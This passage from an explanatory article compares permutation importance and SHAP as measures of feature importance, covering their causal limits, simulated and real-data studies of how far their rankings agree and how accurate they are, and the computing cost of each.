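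The bound is very loose. A constant prediction has a mean squared difference of at most 0.25 from any such model, so the result is informative only if ε is below 0.25/d². With 20 features, this threshold is 0.000625. To guarantee a typical difference of at most 0.1, ε would have to be 0.000025. The bound also applies to an average over shuffled rows, so the difference could be larger on real rows if they are a small share of the possible combinations.

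The theorems concern whether another function can reproduce the model's output, not whether dropping the feature would harm accuracy. Feature C in the linear example has a mean absolute SHAP of 0.40, yet dropping it would improve the predictions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues themselves say better methods exist for eliminating features. An analyst who cares about accuracy can retrain the model without the feature and compare the two models' errors on test data.

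### Why neither score is a causal effect

A feature with a high score may have no effect on the outcome. *Be careful when interpreting predictive models in search of causal insights*, an article in the SHAP documentation by Dillon, LaRiviere and colleagues, simulates 10,000 customers deciding whether to renew a subscription. In an XGBoost model trained on eight features, the discount, advertising spending and the number of bugs the customer reported have the highest mean absolute SHAP values, but all three are misleading guides to action.

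| Feature | Effect suggested by SHAP | True effect on renewal | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discount | Negative | Small, positive | Customers with less need for the product get larger discounts |
| Advertising spending | Positive | None | Spending is correlated with usage and recent upgrades, which do affect renewal |
| Bugs reported | Positive | None | Customers who need the product more report more bugs |
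| Sales calls | Positive, but too small | Positive | Another feature, interactions with the customer, takes part of the credit |
| Economy | Positive | Positive | No other factor interferes |

Encountering bugs makes customers slightly less likely to renew. But the table has no column for how much a customer needs the product, and the number of bugs reported is a partial proxy for that need. Using this proxy is appropriate if the finance department only wants to forecast revenue, but introducing more bugs would not help keep customers.

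Permutation importance has the same limitation. Shuffling the bug reports would remove information about product need and probably increase the error, so the feature would look important for accuracy too.

Advertising spending is misleading for a different reason, because its confounders (the factors that affect both spending and renewal) are in the table. XGBoost favours simple models, and this one column summarises much of what usage and upgrades reveal about renewal. Dillon and colleagues correct for this with double machine learning:

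1. Train a model to predict advertising spending from the possible confounders.
2. Train another model to predict renewal from the same features.
3. Test whether the part of spending that the first model cannot predict is related to the part of renewal that the second cannot predict.

The method correctly finds no evidence that advertising affects renewal (p = 0.85). For sales calls, the analyst should leave out interactions, because sales calls affect renewal partly by causing interactions. A model trained on sales calls alone matches the true effect more closely.

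Double machine learning still wrongly estimates a large negative effect for the discount because it cannot adjust for product need, which nobody recorded. The company could measure the true effect by assigning discounts at random.

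## Comparisons on real and simulated data

For most real datasets, nobody knows how important each feature really is, so a study that runs permutation importance and SHAP on the same model can measure only how closely the two rankings agree. To find out which ranking is more accurate, researchers have to simulate data for which they know each feature's true importance.

### Synthetic loans with a known ranking

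For a Bank of Spain working paper, Alonso and Carbó (2022), in *Accuracy of Explanations of Machine Learning Models for Credit Decisions*, generated 250 datasets of imaginary loans. Each had 45 to 100 features and about 50,000 to 150,000 rows, and 3% to 7% of the borrowers defaulted. The researchers drew every feature separately, from one distribution for borrowers who defaulted and another for those who repaid. Four settings between 0 and 1 controlled how little a feature revealed about default:

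- Overlap is the similarity of the two distributions. At 1 they coincide, and the feature carries no information.
- Noise is the share of values that receive a random addition.
- Corruption is the share of values that move to another row, whether or not that borrower defaulted.
- Sparsity is the share of values that go missing.

The sum of the four settings determined the true ranking, with the lowest sum ranked first. The features were drawn separately, so their correlations stayed between −0.1 and 0.1.

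On each dataset, Alonso and Carbó trained an XGBoost model with 80 trees of depth 3 and a neural network with four hidden layers. They computed SHAP values with TreeSHAP for XGBoost and Deep SHAP for the network, and permutation importance for both. To compare each ranking with the true one, they used rank-biased overlap (RBO):

RBO = (1 − p) Σ_d p^(d−1) A_d

Here A_d is the share of features that the two top-d lists have in common, and p sets how quickly the weights decline. The top ten features carry 27% of the weight when p = 0.99 and 78% when p = 0.925. The table shows averages over the 250 datasets.

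| Model | Emphasis | SHAP | Permutation importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | whole ranking (p = 0.99) | 0.897 | 0.861 |
| XGBoost | top features (p = 0.925) | 0.663 | 0.564 |
| Neural network | whole ranking (p = 0.99) | 0.840 | 0.836 |
| Neural network | top features (p = 0.925) | 0.558 | 0.555 |

SHAP's lead was statistically significant for XGBoost but not for the neural network. The paper's conclusion that SHAP identifies relevant features better therefore depends on the XGBoost results.

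The scores for the whole ranking are less impressive than they look, because by the standard formula two random orderings of 71 features (the average number here) would score about 0.72 with p = 0.99, but only 0.19 with p = 0.925. Even SHAP, the better tool, made large errors near the top of the ranking. In one dataset with 76 features, it ranked the most important feature first but the second and third most important 10th and 15th.

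Alonso and Carbó also checked whether the sizes of the scores matched the settings. A perfect linear match would give a correlation of −1, because a lower sum means a more important feature. For XGBoost, the average correlation was −0.80 for SHAP and −0.62 for permutation importance. For the network, it was −0.58 for SHAP and −0.53 for permutation importance. Part of the difference between the methods may arise because permutation importance tends to grow with the square of a feature's effect, so its scores need not follow a straight line even when they rank the features correctly.

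The "true" ranking is debatable because adding the settings treats them as equally harmful. Suppose one feature has overlap 0.9, noise 0.5, corruption 0.5 and sparsity 0.3, for a sum of 2.2. Another has overlap 0.4, noise 0.75, corruption 0.6 and sparsity 0.5, for a sum of 2.25. The first feature ranks higher because its sum is lower, although its values barely differ between defaulters and other borrowers even without the noise, corruption and sparsity.

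The ranking also describes the data rather than the model, so a score can count as wrong even when it correctly shows that a model neglects a useful feature. To see how much model quality matters, Alonso and Carbó trained 100 weaker XGBoost models on 20 of the datasets. They measured accuracy by the AUC (area under the ROC curve), the chance that a model gives a random defaulter a higher risk than a random borrower who repaid. A 1% higher AUC was associated with a 0.68% higher overlap for SHAP and 0.64% for permutation importance.

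These results apply to large tables with nearly uncorrelated features. Alonso and Carbó acknowledge that real credit data often have stronger correlations, and they leave that case to later research. Stronger correlations could change the comparison considerably, since a correlation of 0.9 distorted the forests' permutation rankings in Hooker and Mentch's simulation.

### Measuring agreement

When the true feature importances are unknown, the agreement a study reports between two methods depends largely on how it measures agreement. Suppose SHAP ranks five features A, B, C, D, E, and permutation importance ranks them B, A, C, E, D. The two top-three lists contain the same features, so their overlap is 100%, but only one of the three, C, has the same rank in both. Spearman's correlation over all five features is 0.8. Kendall's τ is 0.6, because two of the ten pairs are in opposite order.

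Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022). Of these, 22 said they almost always apply several explanation methods to the same prediction. They typically considered methods to disagree when they gave different top features, ordered the features differently or showed opposite directions of effect. Twenty-four considered the raw values from different methods not directly comparable, a caution that applies to permutation importance and SHAP.

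Discussions of conflicting explanations often start with the study, but it covers only methods that explain single predictions. These include SHAP, gradient methods and LIME, which fits a simple model to predictions near one row. The study therefore doesn't show how often SHAP and permutation importance disagree.

### Weather models

*Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 1* (Flora, Potvin and colleagues, 2022) adapted the same kind of measure to global rankings. It used three logistic regressions that predict tornadoes, severe hail and severe wind from 113 features of a forecast storm, and a random forest that predicts from 30 features whether a road surface will freeze. Many of the storm features were strongly correlated. For example, a storm's average intensity often had a correlation of at least 0.7 with its peak intensity.

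On average, two ranking methods shared six of their top ten features but gave only two or three of them the same rank. Two random top tens would share, on average, fewer than one feature if drawn from 113 features and about three if drawn from 30. The reported averages cover several methods besides SHAP and permutation importance, so the figures for this pair could be higher or lower.

Agreement on six features out of ten does not show which list is better. The companion paper, *Comparing Explanation Methods for Traditional Machine Learning Models Part 2* (Flora, Potvin and colleagues, 2022), used methods from Covert and colleagues' work on SAGE to test each ranking's faithfulness, meaning how well it matched the features' contributions to the model's performance. It also covered multi-pass permutation importance, which leaves the most important feature shuffled while the next one is identified.

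When the models used all the features, SHAP was generally more faithful than the permutation methods. Removing redundant features by hand and then discarding more with a lasso-penalised logistic regression left about 30 or fewer of the 113 storm features and 11 of the 30 road features, with almost no loss of accuracy. On these smaller sets, ordinary permutation importance was the most faithful method.

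The test's design favours permutation importance, because it defines faithfulness as how well importance scores match features' contributions to performance, and mean absolute SHAP is calculated without the true outcomes. This makes SHAP's lead on the full feature sets more surprising, and suggests that correlation between features can harm permutation importance enough to cancel its advantage. However, the study did not include gradient-boosted trees or neural networks.

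SHAP did better in Alonso and Carbó's nearly uncorrelated data, which seems to contradict the result from Flora and colleagues, but the two studies judged the rankings against different standards. Alonso and Carbó compared them with the settings that generated the features, while Flora and colleagues compared them with effects on the performance of particular models. Neither result shows that one tool is more accurate in general.

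Removing features also made the methods' rankings more similar. The spread of ranks they gave the same feature fell by a factor of 2 to 10. Some of this drop may be automatic, because a shorter list has fewer ranks. If every method ranked the features at random, cutting the list from 113 features to 30 would reduce the spread almost fourfold. Weaker interactions between features may also have contributed. In the hail and tornado models, the share of variation in predictions that the features' separate effects could not explain fell by about 0.2.

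### Studies that use both tools

Many applied researchers now use both methods and are reassured when the results agree. In earth science, *Revealing the drivers of turbulence anisotropy over flat and complex terrain* (2025) reports that rankings by mean absolute SHAP and permutation importance are generally consistent for the most important variables. The study also uses SHAP to show how the target varies with each feature, which permutation importance cannot do, and measures how much additional variance the top features explain. Measuring the added variance is closer to a test of predictive value than comparing the rankings is.

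The two tools agreed much less in Wang and colleagues' employee data, where their top-ten lists shared at most four features, but this result comes from a single dataset.

Some studies treat the tools as reliable because of their reputation. *Methodology for Comparing Machine Learning Algorithms for Survival Analysis* (2025) applies both methods to models that predict the time until an event such as death, and describes them as recognised and reliable, particularly for tree ensembles. It supports this by citing Lundberg and Lee's paper, which introduced SHAP but did not test it against permutation importance.

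*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) introduces a score based on splitting a model into feature effects and interactions, and compares its global feature rankings with those from three SHAP estimators. The average correlation was 0.913 with TreeSHAP, 0.934 with Kernel SHAP and 0.930 with Deep SHAP. The lowest single correlation was 0.762, with TreeSHAP on bike-rental data. The paper notes that these correlations measure agreement in ranking, not accuracy against a known explanation. Each correlation also compares scores within one type of model, so the results do not show that trees and networks rank the features alike.

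*Unified Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2024) compares SHAP with a perturbation score on the Iris flower dataset, using models that include a neural network and gradient-boosted trees. The perturbation score is related to permutation importance and is computed by changing feature values in test rows. SHAP assigned negligible importance to sepal length and most of the importance to petal length and width, while the perturbation score showed a more noticeable effect of sepal length. This disagreement is hard to settle because sepal length is strongly correlated with petal length, so changing it alone can create unrealistic combinations of measurements. But the models may really respond to such changes, in which case the perturbation score would describe them correctly.

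*Comparing Feature Ranking Methods*, a notebook in the documentation of Flora and colleagues' Python package scikit-explain, plots several rankings side by side. It advises that features ranked highly by several methods are more likely to be robustly important. This is sensible if the methods make different mistakes. But ordinary permutation importance and marginal SHAP can share a mistake, as in the Boston house-price regression that Borgonovo and colleagues studied, where extrapolation distorted both scores. Agreement with a method that avoids extrapolation would be stronger evidence.

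### Do trees and networks rank the same features highly?

In Alonso and Carbó's loan data, SHAP ranked features more accurately for XGBoost than for a neural network, while permutation importance did about equally well for both. On a score that emphasizes the top features, SHAP's closeness to the true ranking was 0.663 for XGBoost and 0.558 for the network, compared with 0.564 and 0.555 for permutation importance.

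Alonso and Carbó suggest that XGBoost's rankings were better because its predictions were more accurate. Its AUC averaged 0.881, compared with 0.831 for the network, and was higher on every dataset. But a less accurate network should also have worse permutation scores, and at the top of the ranking they were hardly worse than XGBoost's. Another possible reason is that TreeSHAP calculates SHAP values exactly, whereas Deep SHAP approximates them. The experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations. Also, two rankings that are equally close to the truth can still differ from each other.

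In an earlier paper, *Comparing Explanations between Random Forests and Artificial Neural Networks*, Harris and Grzes compared explanations of the two kinds of model without using SHAP or permutation importance. For forests, they counted how often a feature appeared on the paths a row followed through the trees. For networks, they used the slope of the output and layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes the prediction back through the layers. Their simulated tables had 300 to 3,000 rows and 6 to 30 features.

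When no feature had any connection to the target, the forest scores were still higher for some features than for others, while the network scores were nearly even in the two tables with the fewest features. When a single feature determined the target, it ranked first in the forest scores but was hard to identify with relevance propagation. Harris and Grzes attribute part of this difference to the models, because a tree must split first on some feature even if none is useful. However, the forests and networks had different explanation methods, which could also account for part of the difference.

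*Variable Importance Recovery in Tabular Foundation Models* (Yasenov and Adams-Cohen, 2026) compared two tabular foundation models, TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2, with XGBoost, LightGBM, CatBoost and a penalised linear regression, using the same importance scores for every model. The scores were LOCO, SAGE and one based on training a model on a single feature at a time. The study did not include permutation importance or SHAP. The simulated tables had 200 or 1,000 rows, 10 or 50 features, and correlations of 0, 0.5 or 0.9 within certain pairs of features. Combined with four types of target function, these gave 48 settings, each repeated 50 times.

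A separate true value was calculated for each score, because even a known formula does not have one true importance ranking. In one example, the target is Z × W plus noise, and the data also include Q, which is correlated with Z but is not in the formula. No feature predicts the target alone. If the correlation is 0.9 and all three features have a variance of 1, the true LOCO values of Z, W and Q are 0.19, 1 and 0. The true SAGE values, which divide the explained variance using the Shapley formula, are 0.23, 0.635 and 0.135. Giving credit to Q is therefore an error under LOCO but correct under SAGE.

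The table shows average results for some of the comparisons. F1 is the share of the top k features that are truly important, where k is the number of truly important features.

| Score | Target function | Measure | Foundation models | Boosted trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature at a time | nonlinear | F1 | 0.91–0.94 | 0.77–0.85 |
| LOCO | nonlinear | rank correlation | 0.81–0.82 | 0.74–0.78 |
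| LOCO | interactions only | rank correlation | 0.73–0.75 | 0.65–0.71 |
| SAGE | nonlinear | rank correlation | 0.80–0.81 | 0.79–0.82 |

Foundation models did clearly better on single-feature scores, somewhat better on LOCO and about the same on SAGE. Part of the single-feature advantage may be due to the boosted trees keeping the settings chosen for the full table when retrained on one feature, which probably made them overfit. The SAGE results cover only the tables with 10 features.

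Models that predicted more accurately usually, but not always, gave better importance scores. The foundation models had lower average error than the boosted trees for all four types of target. But LOCO found the important features less reliably with TabPFN-3 (F1 of 0.67) and TabICLv2 (0.57) than with the boosted trees (0.75 on average) when the data had 1,000 rows, 50 features, a correlation of 0.9 and a target made only of interactions.

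Schwartz and colleagues ranked 87 features of real LendingClub loans using three models. They used TreeSHAP for XGBoost, coefficients for a logistic regression, and the built-in scores of an explainable boosting machine (EBM), which adds up a separate curve for each feature. XGBoost and the EBM had the same top ten features, and the logistic regression shared nine of them. But XGBoost agreed with the EBM on only three exact positions and with the logistic regression on four. As in the weather models, the rankings agreed better on which features mattered than on their order. The comparison covers only one dataset and does not include a neural network.

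Comparing one tree model with one network also doesn't show how much each ranking changes when the model is retrained. In Caraker and colleagues' tumour data, rankings from networks were even less stable than those from XGBoost, so the rankings from a tree model and a network may differ no more than those from two networks. To attribute a difference to the type of model, a researcher would need to train several models of each type.

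### Retraining on the top features

Another test is to choose features with each ranking, retrain a model on them and measure its accuracy. Schwartz and colleagues did this with SHAP on the LendingClub data. They trained on loans issued up to July 2015 and tested on those issued from August 2015 to December 2018. About 20% of the loans ended in default.

SHAP can divide importance among correlated features in misleading ways, so they also tried removing redundant features. They looked for highly correlated pairs among the top 25 features and dropped the lower-ranked feature from each pair, unless it was in the top ten, until 20 features remained.

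| Features | XGBoost AUC | EBM AUC |
|---|---|---|
| All 87 | 0.6687 | 0.6744 |
| Top 20 by SHAP | 0.6641 | 0.6720 |
| 20 features after removing correlated ones | 0.6658 | 0.6725 |

Removing correlated features raised the AUC by 0.0017 for XGBoost and 0.0005 for the EBM. Schwartz and colleagues conclude that the method can improve performance, but gains this small on one split of one dataset could come from chance. A stronger result is that adding features beyond the top ten did not substantially improve performance, so a bank could use a much simpler model and lose little accuracy.

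Schwartz and colleagues did not test permutation importance, so their experiment does not show that SHAP selects features better. A direct comparison would use each method to select the same number of features, retrain the same type of model on each selection, and repeat this over many splits and datasets.

Even then, the difference might be small. Flora and colleagues discarded about three quarters of their storm features using correlations and a lasso, without permutation importance or SHAP, and the models performed almost as well as before. When many features are near-substitutes, models using quite different lists of features can be equally accurate. Very short lists would be a harder test, because each wrong choice would reduce accuracy more.

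### Running time

SHAP often requires more computation than permutation importance, as *Entity-Specific Cyber Risk Assessment using InsurTech Empowered Risk Factors* (2025) notes in a comparison of importance methods for insurance models. How much more depends on the model and the SHAP variant.

For a network with 20 features and 10,000 rows of data, permutation importance with five shuffles takes about 1 million predictions. Permutation sampling for SHAP, with 100 background rows and one random feature order per row, takes 21 million. Deep SHAP needs far less computation.

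Analysts often save time by explaining fewer rows. The scikit-explain notebook calculates SHAP values for only 10 rows, with 100 background rows, while its permutation importance uses a tenth of the table and five shuffles. Ten rows give a very rough global score. If a feature's SHAP values are normally distributed around zero, the standard error of its mean absolute SHAP value is about 24% of the score. Two features with similar scores could easily swap ranks, and an analyst might mistake this sampling noise for a disagreement between the methods.

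For boosted trees, SHAP can be faster than permutation importance. A prediction takes about six steps in a tree of depth 6, while the original TreeSHAP takes up to 64 × 6² = 2,304 steps for the tree's 64 leaves. But TreeSHAP covers all the features at once, whereas permutation importance with five shuffles needs five more predictions for each additional feature. By this rough count, TreeSHAP is faster when there are more than about 77 features. Interventional TreeSHAP with 100 background rows takes about 6,400 steps per tree, which raises the break-even point to about 213 features. Actual times also depend on the software and hardware, and newer algorithms such as Quadrature-TreeSHAP lower the break-even point.
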